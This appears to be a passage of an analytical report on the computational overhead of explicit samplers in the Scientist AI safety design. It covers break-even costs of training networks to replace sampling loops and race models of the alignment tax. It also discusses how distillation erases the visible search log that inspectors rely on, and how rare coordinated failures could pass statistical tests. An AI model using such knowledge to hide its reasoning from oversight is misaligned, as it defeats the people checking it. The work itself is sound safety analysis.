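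Zhang and colleagues keep ten hypotheses instead of one. In their Metropolis-Hastings version, a language model applies each hypothesis to a batch of ten examples, proposes a revision and applies the revision to the same batch. The code then accepts or rejects the revision based on how much better or worse it predicts the labels. Their SMC version also weights and resamples the hypotheses. Each final prediction averages over all ten hypotheses, much like the average over explanations in the Scientist AI formula.

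Each step takes three model calls for each of ten hypotheses, or 30 in all, while revising a single hypothesis takes two, so the expected compute ratio is 15. With Llama-3-70B on one chip, the measured time ratio was 14.7 for Metropolis-Hastings and 15.8 for SMC when compared with a single run of the single-hypothesis method, and about 3 when compared with five independent runs. Unlike with Power-SMC, running the hypotheses in parallel did not make up for the extra computation.

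The extra computation helped most when wrong explanations were common. In one task, the model had to discover that a label depended on whether four digits had an even sum. A plain vote among five independent runs was right 67.2 percent of the time, because incorrect rules outvoted the correct one, while SMC reached 100 percent. Adding more runs would not reliably fix this, since they would often produce the same wrong rules, so voting might not match SMC however many runs it used. On an easier task, separating two clusters of points, the vote scored 99.2 percent and took a third as long as the two samplers, which both scored 98.3 percent.

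These were small artificial problems with 100 training examples and 60 test examples, and Zhang and colleagues repeated each only three times. The samplers were also only approximately Bayesian. The acceptance rule uses the fit to the data but omits the prior and the q terms, because the code cannot compute the probability the language model assigns to a whole hypothesis. A Scientist AI that favours short theories would need to put a prior back in. The study also did not test whether the resulting probabilities were calibrated. On the even-sum task, the Metropolis-Hastings version disagreed internally on 29, 30 and 3 of the 60 test points in its three runs. This disagreement gives a user some warning of doubt, but it is not a measured probability of error.

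Another test is relevant to LawZero's system 2 route, which has no accept-or-reject step. Zhang and colleagues removed that step from their Metropolis-Hastings sampler but kept everything else, including the ten hypotheses and the averaging. Accuracy on the even-sum task fell from 97.2 to 75.0 percent. LawZero's procedure differs in other ways, and its Predictor estimates how likely each statement is before the system uses it. But in this experiment, much of the benefit of the extra computation came from rejecting bad explanations, and averaging over multiple explanations did not make up for removing that step.

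## When training a network to replace the sampler becomes cheaper

An operator who runs an explicit sampler pays for it again with every query. Training a network to give similar answers costs a lot once and little afterwards. The break-even count is the number of queries at which the two bills are equal:

n* = C / (c_sampler − c_network)

C is the cost of training, and c_sampler and c_network are the costs of one answer from the sampler and from the trained network. If the answers are equally accurate, c_sampler is k times c_network, and the formula becomes n* = C / ((k − 1) · c_network). The larger the overhead, the fewer queries it takes for the savings to cover the cost of training. With the same C and c_network, a sampler with a k of 1.1 has to run 90 times as many queries to reach that point as one with a k of 10.

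### Four worked cases

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, calculated the count for four tasks. They use networks that fill in a masked sequence step by step, as Dream-7B does. A score r(x) rates each finished sample, and the sampler draws samples in proportion to

p(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p(x) is the network's own probability for the sample and a smaller β gives the score more influence. If the score is the logarithm of a likelihood and β is 1, this is Bayes' rule with the network as the prior, so the method bears on posteriors as well as on design tasks.

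The difficulty is that SMC has to weigh unfinished candidates, while the score applies only to finished ones. The ideal weight depends on the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways of finishing a candidate, a quantity called the twist function. Ordinary SMC estimates it by finishing each candidate M times at every step and scoring the results. Over T steps, one sample costs

c_SMC = T · c_net + T · M · c_score

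where c_net is the cost of one run of the network and c_score the cost of one scoring.

Contrastive distribution matching trains a small extra output layer, or head, to predict the twist function directly. The slow sampler first produces a stock of good finished samples. Training then raises the head's predictions on partly masked copies of those samples and lowers them on samples drawn using the head's own current predictions. Masking a finished sample again costs almost nothing, so each one can serve for many updates. After training, a sample costs

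c_CDM = T · c_net + T · c_head + c_score

The network computes only the inner estimate. The outer SMC loop still runs, and the true score is used once, at the last step.

In the protein task, the network writes an amino-acid sequence together with the shape it should fold into, in 20 steps. To score a candidate, a separate folding model predicts the shape from the sequence and measures how far it is from the intended one. That takes 1.356 seconds, against 0.034 for a run of the network. Scoring four completions at each of the 20 steps requires 80 folding runs, for a total of about 109 seconds per sample. With the trained head, each sample needs only one folding run and takes about 2 seconds. Training the head takes 6 hours, or 21,600 seconds, and saves 107.1 seconds per sample, so it makes up the training time after about 202 samples.

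| Task | SMC (seconds per sample) | With trained head (seconds per sample) | Cost ratio | Training (hours) | Break-even (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 109.158 | 2.037 | 53.6 | 6.00 | 202 |
| Regulatory DNA design | 2.779 | 0.517 | 5.37 | 1.08 | 1,716 |
| Toxic text generation | 1.864 | 1.437 | 1.30 | 6.73 | 56,727 |
| Language-model alignment | 6.770 | 3.857 | 1.75 | 54.96 | 67,940 |

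Differences in the compute needed to score a candidate explain most of the spread. Scoring one candidate takes 40 times as much compute as running the network once in the protein task, about the same amount in the DNA task, and a third as much for toxic text. A Scientist AI whose Predictor scores every candidate would probably fall near the DNA and language-model rows, because each scoring would mean running a large network. If the sampler had to call a physical simulation for each candidate, it would fall near the protein row.

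These counts are in samples, and a query uses many samples. A run with 16 candidates takes 16 times as much compute and returns 16 weighted samples, so the protein head saves as much compute as its training used after about 13 such runs, and the language-model head does so after about 4,250.

The figures also rest on generous assumptions. Kim and colleagues computed the hours from timings of single operations on one NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000 chip. The 55 hours for the language model are therefore a calculated equivalent for that chip, as the actual training used four B200 chips. Kim and colleagues also assume that updating the head takes no time and that training and use involve the same number of candidates. They leave out the original training of the network, which both methods need. The formula has no term for tuning, failed runs or salaries. If getting the head right took ten full training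 runs, every count would rise tenfold, but the count for protein design would still be about 2,000 samples.

### What happens to quality

Kim and colleagues found that, at equal running time, the trained head scored highest on all four tasks, including on a second score that was not used in training. Ordinary SMC matched it only on the main DNA score.

Cutting the training examples too far hurt performance. The DNA head did as well with half of the usual finished samples as with all of them. With a sixteenth, the average DNA score at 16 candidates fell from 5.56 to 1.65, and going from 4 candidates to 16 brought no improvement. Training only on the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples did similar damage. A head trained without good samples can't steer the search towards them, and a larger search at query time does not make up for it.

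They also compared the head with methods that retrain the generating network itself to produce high-scoring samples. Those methods tended to produce many near-copies of a few outputs, while SMC with the trained head kept more variety at a similar score. Losing that variety would make a Scientist AI worse, so it matters how much of the sampling loop an operator replaces with a trained network.

### Training the whole loop away

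*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, October 2026) removes the loop from power sampling. It replaces Power-SMC, the faster visible sampler that the same group published in February 2026. During training, the model writes 16 candidate answers, and a frozen copy of the original model weights and resamples them as Power-SMC would. The model then learns, without an answer key, to make the highly weighted answers more likely.

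Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.8 percent of 250 MATH500 problems right with one low-temperature answer and 79.2 percent with a 16-candidate sampler. After training, it got 78.4 percent right with a single answer, achieving 94 percent of the sampler's gain.

Training breaks even once the compute it saves equals the compute it used, and the size of the training run lets us roughly estimate when that happens. The run had 300 steps, each with two questions and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote 9,600 answers. The sampler writes 16 answers per query and the trained model writes one, which saves 15 answers per query. If only writing answers took compute, training would break even after 640 queries. If scoring the answers and updating the weights made each training answer take five times as much compute as an ordinary one, it would break even after 3,200 queries. A service that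 handles a million queries a day reaches 3,200 in under five minutes.

At that volume, the operator has a strong incentive to replace the sampler, because doing so cuts inference compute by about 94 percent and loses less than a point of accuracy. But it also loses the record of rejected candidates and weights, which was the reason for accepting the overhead.

Switching the sampler back on after training would not restore much. Sampling 16 candidates from the trained model added only 1.6 points, compared with 12.4 before training. If an inspector required the operator to run the loop, the inspector would see a search that hardly changed the answer, because most of the selection would already have happened inside the network.

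Records kept for oversight further reduce the computation needed to train a replacement. In the protein task, generating the slow SMC samples takes 97 percent of the training computation. An operator who has already run the sampler for customers and logged the results can reuse those samples. The remaining training takes about 650 seconds of computation, which the network saves within six or seven further samples. For language-model alignment, reusing logged samples lowers the number of further samples needed to recover the training computation from 67,940 to about 8,400. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) makes this reuse a regular procedure, in which SMC runs guided by a partly trained network supply the examples for its next round of training.

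LawZero's design deliberately trains part of the search into the network's weights. During training, the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data, and the Predictor learns by assigning probabilities to them, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The 2025 paper had already predicted that training on generated explanations would make the network's predictions more coherent. This is compatible with LawZero's main safety argument, which depends on what training rewards, but an operator who removes the loop loses the extra protection of a visible search.

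Losing the search log matters less than it might seem, for two reasons. First, an inspector may learn little from the log. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues graded every candidate in eleven tests and found that the share of the final weight on correct answers matched the share of answers that were correct, to within half a percentage point, so reading the weights would not have helped anyone pick out the right answer. Second, fast networks are easier to test in bulk. *GenSBI* (2026), which describes a software package for inference from simulations, points to a check called simulation-based calibration. The tester draws known true values, simulates data from each and checks whether the stated probabilities are right on average. This takes hundreds or thousands of posteriors, too many for a method that starts afresh on each case. Replacing the sampler therefore gives an operator better statistics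 on the answers but no record of each search. The statistics are good for detecting ordinary errors but of little use for detecting a rare, coordinated failure that the test cases don't trigger.

### Queries that vary and targets that move

The incentive weakens when training on some queries doesn't help with others. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) includes this limit in its definition of amortized inference, which covers only queries drawn from a stated distribution. If the network works on a share f of queries and the operator sends the rest to the sampler, the break-even count becomes n*/f. With f at one in ten, protein design would need about 2,000 samples instead of 202. Poor transfer therefore delays the replacement more often than it prevents it, provided the operator can tell which queries the network will get wrong.

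Training also transferred better than one might expect in the power-sampling experiment. The training questions were school word problems, yet the model's single-answer score on AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, rose from 4.2 to 10.8 percent. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, four models gained between 3.5 and 5.3 points. The models seem to have learned a general tendency to favour answers to which they assign high probability throughout, and this tendency carries over between subjects. There is no reason to expect knowledge of which explanations fit a particular river or drug to carry over in the same way.

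For a unique question, search works better than training. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) compares repeated sampling with brief training on the task at hand, using code-generation problems and equal compute. One sample succeeded 53.3 percent of the time, and the best of 16 succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. The briefly trained model reached 30.6 percent, worse than a single sample from the original model. The test covered few tasks, but the gap is large, and the result agrees with the formula because a training run that serves one query can't spread its compute over others.

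A changing target has a similar effect, because a trained head is tied to the score it learned, and a posterior changes whenever new data arrives. Retraining is worthwhile only if more than n* samples are needed before the next change. A laboratory that revises its scoring rule every week would have to draw 67,940 samples a week to justify retraining in the language-model case. In the protein case it would need 202, and designers routinely generate more candidates than that before they test any in the laboratory. At a million queries a day, replacing a loop with a trained network that breaks even after 3,200 queries would be worthwhile even if the target changed daily.

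Training a network to replace the sampler may reduce quality in a way that ordinary tests miss. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher's scores on their own answers. In some settings, training made these models more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues saw a weak version of this pattern on MATH500. With 16 candidates, at least one was correct on 82.4 percent of problems before training and 81.6 percent after, a difference small enough to be chance. Customers who want one good answer would not notice such a loss, though it would matter to a user who relies on the system to raise unlikely but dangerous explanations.

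Cost alone is most likely to justify keeping the sampler when there are few queries, scoring takes little compute, or the target changes often. Unfamiliar questions fall into this group, and the case for visible search is also strongest for them. An operator could train a network on routine queries and keep the sampler for the rest, though the transfer from word problems to programming suggests that the effects of training on routine answers will spread to other answers.

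### Designs that keep part of the loop

An operator can use trained networks to replace only part of a sampler. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps an MCMC loop and divides the unknowns of a statistical model into blocks. In a study of school mathematics results, for example, one block describes a single school and another describes a country. On each sweep, the code redraws each block given the current values of the others. It uses trained networks for the blocks that are difficult and compute-intensive to sample, and conventional formulas or MCMC steps for the rest.

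How much time a network saves depends on what it replaces. For the school data on 256,416 pupils, exact formulas exist for every block, and a sampler using them ran 10.4 times as fast as the one using networks. For bicycle hire in New York, where no such formulas exist, the networks produced more than three times as many effective samples per second as NUTS, a widely used MCMC method, on the larger test sets. The full model, with 1,427 stations, took 157 minutes, while a conventional run had not finished after a day.

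This design is also easier to adapt when the target changes. If the upper levels of a theory change but its smallest parts stay the same, the operator keeps the trained networks and changes only the code around them. Stevenson and colleagues trained one network, in about three hours, to infer how an individual makes decisions under distraction. They then used it without retraining in a much larger model of 5,015 people across 34 datasets, which took under 11 minutes to fit.

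Every sweep stays visible, including the order of the updates and the value of every unknown. But the method has no step that accepts or rejects the networks' draws, so running a longer chain doesn't correct the error if a network is slightly wrong. Removing that step greatly reduced accuracy in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

Stevenson and colleagues prove that the damage can be far larger than the network's average error. Their example has two yes-or-no unknowns, one of which the network redraws. The network is exactly right except in the rare case where the other unknown is "yes". It should then choose evenly between the two values, but it nearly always picks "yes". The chain seldom enters that situation but can hardly leave it. When the example is set up so that "yes" to both has a true probability of about 1 percent, the chain spends about 98 percent of its time there. The log of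 sweeps would look orderly to an inspector even though the chain was converging on the wrong answer. The errors were much milder in their real applications. The main parameters agreed closely with the reference samplers, though a classifier could tell the two methods' full sets of bicycle estimates apart every time.

Some earlier methods keep an exact check by letting a network propose each MCMC move and then applying the usual acceptance test, so a bad network slows sampling but does not change the final distribution. Contrastive distribution matching has a similar safeguard. Its last step uses the true score, so the results approach the correct target as the number of candidates grows, even if the head is poor. With few candidates, a poor head can still make the results worse.

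An operator would next want to remove the check. In the protein task, the check is a final folding run that takes 1.36 of the remaining 2.04 seconds per sample. Removing it would cut the time per sample by another two-thirds, but nothing would then correct the head's mistakes.

A network can also replace only the scoring of explanations, while MCMC still does the search. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes methods in which a network learns how probable each explanation makes the data, and ordinary MCMC proposes explanations and uses these scores to accept or reject them. This avoids running a simulation for every candidate but doesn't reduce the number of MCMC steps. People can still read the whole search, but not how the network produces the scores that guide it, much as in LawZero's division between the Explainer and the Predictor.

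A smaller model can propose candidates while the large model still evaluates them. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a language model with 1 billion parameters to write the candidates and one with 8 billion to weigh them. When used for power sampling, the pair had a single-answer accuracy 10 percent higher than the large model alone. This arrangement reduces the overhead while keeping its benefits, because each proposal takes less compute and a small network has less capacity for hidden search.

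*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) keeps the loop and trains the network to do well as one part of a fixed search procedure. With a budget of N samples, each answer still takes N times the compute of a single sample, so the method saves compute only if better samples allow a smaller N. It helps visibility because the network learns to depend on the loop. An operator who later removed the loop would have a model trained for a different job and would need to train it again.

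## How much overhead could survive competition

An operator who keeps the visible sampler spends extra compute on a safety property that a rival can do without. Whether the operator can keep doing so depends on how far the overhead puts it behind rivals and on what customers will pay for.

### The alignment tax

Safety researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax. The term goes back to a 2019 EA Global conference talk by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, also presented in the post *AI alignment landscape*. Wiktionary lists the talk as the first recorded use and adds that Christiano credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano describes a developer who wants an AI that is competent and robustly tries to do what the developer wants. If the two aims conflict, the tax is, in his words, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". *Industrial Policy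 for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines it in economic terms as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one.

The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety research, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum, aligning a system removes all its performance, which leaves a choice between an unaligned AI and none. The overhead factor k measures the part of the tax that comes from computing answers, and k = 1 means that this part is zero.

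The same entry credits Christiano with two ways to deal with the tax, which are to reduce it and to find people willing to accept it. Trained components and more efficient samplers reduce it, but part of the overhead is the visible search itself, and someone has to be willing to accept that part.

How much overhead a system can sustain depends on what it is for. According to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, Christiano wants aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has aimed for a narrow aligned system that does a limited job without causing a catastrophe. A narrow system needs a funder but no customers, so it could run with a k of 50 if the funder had the money. A Scientist AI meant to replace ordinary models has to compete with them for customers and chips.

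Whether a company adopts a safety measure depends on more than how much usefulness it would lose. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* calls lost usefulness one important predictor of political feasibility, but says it may not explain most of it. A measure with a k of 1.1 can still fail because nobody in the company has time to build it.

### Safety in a race

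Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

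If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team, and s cannot exceed 1. At full enmity the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, because anything more would let the second team win by dropping its own precautions. With less enmity the leader can spend more than its lead, since the second team would rather see a fairly safe rival succeed than win with a riskier system of its own.

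The formulas imply that a close race leaves little safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. Halving enmity lowers it to 42 percent, while having five teams at full enmity raises it to 83 percent. A larger µ always lowers the risk, because skill then matters more to who wins and cutting corners helps less. Knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk. If the two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster at full enmity would be 50 percent instead of 67.

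This suggests that a developer can sustain an overhead only to the extent that it is ahead. But the model assumes a race with one finish and one prize, while companies sell answers every day and several can stay in business, so it probably understates the overhead a company could sustain in an ordinary market. It may be about right for a company that believes the first very capable system will decide everything.

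In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay a cost c that unsafe ones avoid, and they advance at speed 1 while unsafe ones advance at a speed s greater than 1. An explicit sampler imposes both burdens if the developer also uses it in its own research. A rich company may easily absorb the cost but still be unable to accept the loss of speed.

One might expect the overhead to become easier to bear as computing gets cheaper. Jensen and colleagues found that this depends on how fast danger grows with performance. In their model a developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

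p = B · X_p^β and s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and s is the odds that the developer causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive each use is, α and β measure the returns to each, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. If developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

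Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price cut lets a developer double both budgets. Performance rises by 41 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent, but if θ is 1.5, they fall by 16 percent, even though the developer uses twice as much compute for safety. Redwood Research is more hopeful about a reasonable developer, whose safety budget it expects to grow with further capability research when capability has diminishing returns. Both views can be true, since a developer with a larger safety budget may still be less safe.

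### Turning an overhead into a delay

The race models measure safety in units of lead, and k is a ratio of costs, so comparing them requires a conversion. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. An answer that costs a rival 1 today will cost the rival g^(−t) in t years, and a developer with overhead k will pay k · g^(−t). That developer's cost comes down to 1 when

t = ln k / ln g

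The overhead is therefore a standing delay. The developer can always offer, at a given cost, what the rival offered t years earlier.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. With g = 6, a k of 2 is a delay of 4.6 months and a k of 10 is a delay of about 15 months. However, that rate describes the compute needed to train a model, while k concerns the compute needed to answer a query. Better training often produces smaller models that take less compute to run, but the two compute requirements need not fall together.

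In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running benchmarks on current and past models. The price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which limits the effect of competition on prices, and removed the fall in hardware prices. That left a decline of about threefold a year.

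| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Delay at k = 2 | Delay at k = 10 | Delay at k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Running costs, better algorithms only | 7.6 months | 25 months | 45 months |
| 5-fold | Running prices, low estimate | 5.2 months | 17 months | 31 months |
| 6-fold | Training, better algorithms only | 4.6 months | 15 months | 28 months |
| 10-fold | Running prices, high estimate | 3.6 months | 12 months | 22 months |

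The last column compares a sampler that keeps 64 candidates on a busy server with a rival that reaches the same accuracy in one run.

The five- and tenfold rows fit an operator that benefits from cheaper chips and stronger competition as much as its rivals do, but they may be too optimistic for the sampler. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also uses a fall of 5 to 10 times a year but warns that it may slow, because very small models may lack general abilities however developers train them. It also says that heavily distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones, seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A Scientist AI has to give sound probabilities on unfamiliar questions, and the cost of that may be falling more slowly than the cost of passing a test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that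 the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A fall of exactly tenfold over those 23 months would be 3.3-fold a year, near the top row of the table.

Prices by market tier have fallen more slowly still. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship models show no clear trend. At the economy rate, a k of 2 would be a delay of 13 months. This overstates the delay because the formula uses the price of a fixed capability, which has fallen faster than the tier's price, since today's economy models are much better than those from 2023.

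The formula can be rearranged to give the largest overhead that a lead of L years can cover, k = g^L. With running prices falling five- to tenfold a year, a developer three months ahead could have a k of 1.5 to 1.8 and still match its nearest rival on cost. A six-month lead would cover 2.2 to 3.2, and a full year 5 to 10. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is the overhead the leader could carry at full enmity. A developer with no lead could not carry any overhead without falling behind.

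The calculation assumes that k stays constant, but it may change. For the serial sampler that Karan and Du tested, the number of extra tokens per ordinary token grows in proportion to the text's length. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, partly because of larger reasoning demands. If texts doubled in length every year and the sampler's settings stayed the same, k would double too, adding another 3.6 to 5.2 months to the delay each year. Better samplers would lower k, and a sampler four times as fast would offset two years of such growth.

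The delay also applies only to capability at a given price. A customer willing to pay k times as much can have the answer today. Epoch AI reports that the frontier gains 14 points a year on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. At that pace, a delay of 3.6 to 5.2 months is worth at most 4 to 6 points, and one of 12 to 17 months at most 14 to 20. These are upper limits because some of the frontier's gain comes from models that cost more to run, so capability at a fixed price presumably rises more slowly.

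### What a delay does to a developer's chances

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the value of a head start. In its model, three companies go through a takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies that race take 18 months. Arriving earlier raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain.

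Gan does not model an inference overhead, but the formula for arrival dates can take one. Research in the model speeds up with the square root of the compute spent on it, and that compute keeps growing. If one company needed k times as much compute for the same research, its takeoff period of T months would satisfy

2^(T/12) = 1 + √k · (2^1.5 − 1)

A k of 2 gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months, and a k of 10 gives 33.1 months, a delay of 15.1. These delays are close to the 4.6 and 15 months from the sixfold training rate, but the match is partly luck because Gan's growth rates are assumptions about a future period.

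With two rivals on schedule, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to 27 percent at k = 2 and to 14 percent at k = 10. The prize is half of what the companies stand to gain, and the other half does not depend on winning. If no catastrophe occurs, the slower company's expected gain is therefore about 10 percent lower at k = 2 and 29 percent lower at k = 10, before any discount for later arrival. A board might accept a 10 percent loss for a large gain in safety, but a 29 percent loss would be much harder to defend to investors.

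These percentages depend on the value of a head start, which is a weak point in the model. Gan chose that value so that racing companies would put half their compute into research, and did not estimate it from sales or market shares. If a head start were worth twice as much, the chance of winning at k = 2 would fall to 21 percent.

An overhead on customers' answers can also slow research, because both use the same chips. Gan assumes that a company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. If every customer answer took twice as much compute, and the company served the same number of answers on the same chips, customers would take 90 percent and research would have 5 percent left. The takeoff period would then last 33 months, the same as with a tenfold overhead on research alone. A real company would raise prices, ration answers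 or buy more chips before it let that happen. The example still shows why a company short of chips would resist a k of 2 across its whole service but might accept a k of 10 on one percent of it, which would take only about 4 percent of its compute.

If all the companies bore the same overhead, none would fall behind, because only differences in arrival dates affect the prize. Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow down less than it does, or not at all. A rule that held all three companies to the pace that is best for them jointly would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69.

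Two other recent models examine when rivals would hold back together without a rule requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has two evenly matched firms pausing together permanently. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk relative to their profits would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot observe one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other gives way first. Poor observation is a serious problem for an explicit sampler, because a network trained to imitate it can give nearly the same answers, so a rival would have trouble telling from outside whether a company still ran the sampler.

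Falling behind may make a company drop its precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what the opponent had just done. People in a laboratory game risk far less than a company does, but the pattern is still a problem for a voluntary overhead, because the overhead puts a company behind, where participants were most inclined to give up safety.

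Making safety easier to achieve doesn't fully solve this either. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lets users test whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems, and *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical research alone may not be enough. In Gan's model, racing companies offset part of a safety gain by moving more compute into research. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the original speed, but only to 66 percent once companies respond. By the same reasoning, a company that halved its sampler's overhead might use part of the saving to go faster.

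### What customers pay for

Customers see both price and quality, which k combines by holding quality fixed. Considering them separately shows when a sampler is worth its price. In Azizi and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, a sampler with 64 candidates was right 8.7 percentage points more often than one low-temperature answer. Suppose an ordinary answer costs one cent and the sampler's answer costs 64 cents on a busy server. The customer should pay the extra 63 cents if a correct answer is worth more than about $7.20 to them, which would be true for many engineering or legal questions but not for most homework questions.

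A customer gains no accuracy by paying for the sampler when a rival is equally accurate. The GRPO-trained version of the same model scored higher with a single answer than the sampler did, so against that rival only the sampler's safety could justify the 63 cents.

The prices of reasoning models are only limited evidence of how much overhead customers would accept. Du found that these models cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that do not reason at length. Companies continue to offer them at such prices, so some customers evidently pay many times more for extra computation during inference. The rising cost of running frontier models, which Gundlach and colleagues measured, also suggests that developers expect demand for better answers. But list prices don't show how much customers bought, and those customers were paying for better answers. With a k of 31.5, they would have to pay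 the same premium for an answer no better than a rival's.

Price competition makes even a modest premium harder to charge. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given level of performance has fallen partly because of economic forces, alongside better hardware and algorithms. This suggests that sellers have trouble holding a price once rivals offer the same performance for less. Some customers also look beyond the leading American developers, as Airbnb does in using Qwen, a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights. One company's choice doesn't show how many others would switch, but the operator of a sampler would be asking such customers to pay more for an equally good answer to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others.

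A company could also absorb an overhead by lowering quality instead of raising its price. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's small model scores 10 points lower on a capability index than its large one and costs 1/32 as much per task. If each doubling of cost adds the same number of points, the five doublings between the models add 2 points each. The company could then cover an overhead of 2 at the same price by offering a model 2 points weaker, and an overhead of 10 by offering one 6.6 points weaker. Customers with ordinary tasks would probably mind a small loss of quality less than a doubled price.

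Compute is also only part of the price. If it made up half the price, a k of 2 would raise the price by 50 percent, and a company with a wide margin might absorb some of the increase. Companies with the narrowest margins, such as those that host open models, would be able to absorb the least.

Some customers may pay for safety itself, though this is so far mostly a prediction. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI and that a KPMG Canada research head sees a widening gap in trust. A company that could insure one system but not another would have a financial reason to accept an overhead. The article also cites a market researcher's forecast that sales of products for AI trust, risk and security will grow nearly 500 percent to $21 billion by 2035. That forecast covers far more than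 visible inference, for which no insurer in the article offers a discount.

The evidence that an overhead could survive competition is strongest for customers who pay for accuracy they cannot get elsewhere. For those customers, the sampler has to compete with the reasoning model, which has its own overhead. For routine work, where several models are good enough, the developer would have to accept a lower margin or lower model quality to offset an overhead of even 1.5.

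### Bengio's case that it need not cost more

Bengio expects the design to avoid most of this problem. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, recorded in April 2026, he said, "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different." He reasons that Scientist AI can use the same networks, training methods and raw text as current models. Only the training objective and the presentation of the data change, so LawZero can adopt improvements that others make to memory or continual learning. If he is right, this also supports the delay formula's assumption that both sides benefit from the same progress.

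The remark is about training. Bengio describes the Predictor as a neural network "with some extra apparatus around it", similar to written reasoning, but doesn't estimate how much compute the apparatus uses per answer. A network could take the same compute to train as a rival and still need 120 runs for each answer.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, suggested that using Scientist AI to monitor an ordinary model would roughly double the compute for the complete system, because a company would have to build two models. Bengio called this "roughly right" but added that a company that uses a full-scale language model as its monitor already doubles its costs. The Scientist AI monitor might have a k near 1 compared with that company's system, but closer to 2 compared with a system that has a small classifier or no monitor. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio says he expects a guardrail to need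 less compute than the model it checks, since predicting harm is a narrower task.

Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that support one another, as in a proof, and would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. If this made its answers more accurate, the tax would shrink or become a gain. Wiblin objected that companies would already be investing heavily if they believed this. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand the proposal, because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition left them no attention for a different approach. LawZero published the mathematics in July 2026, so lack of attention is now the main explanation. That is plausible for companies in a close race, but if it is right, they might not switch even at k = 1.

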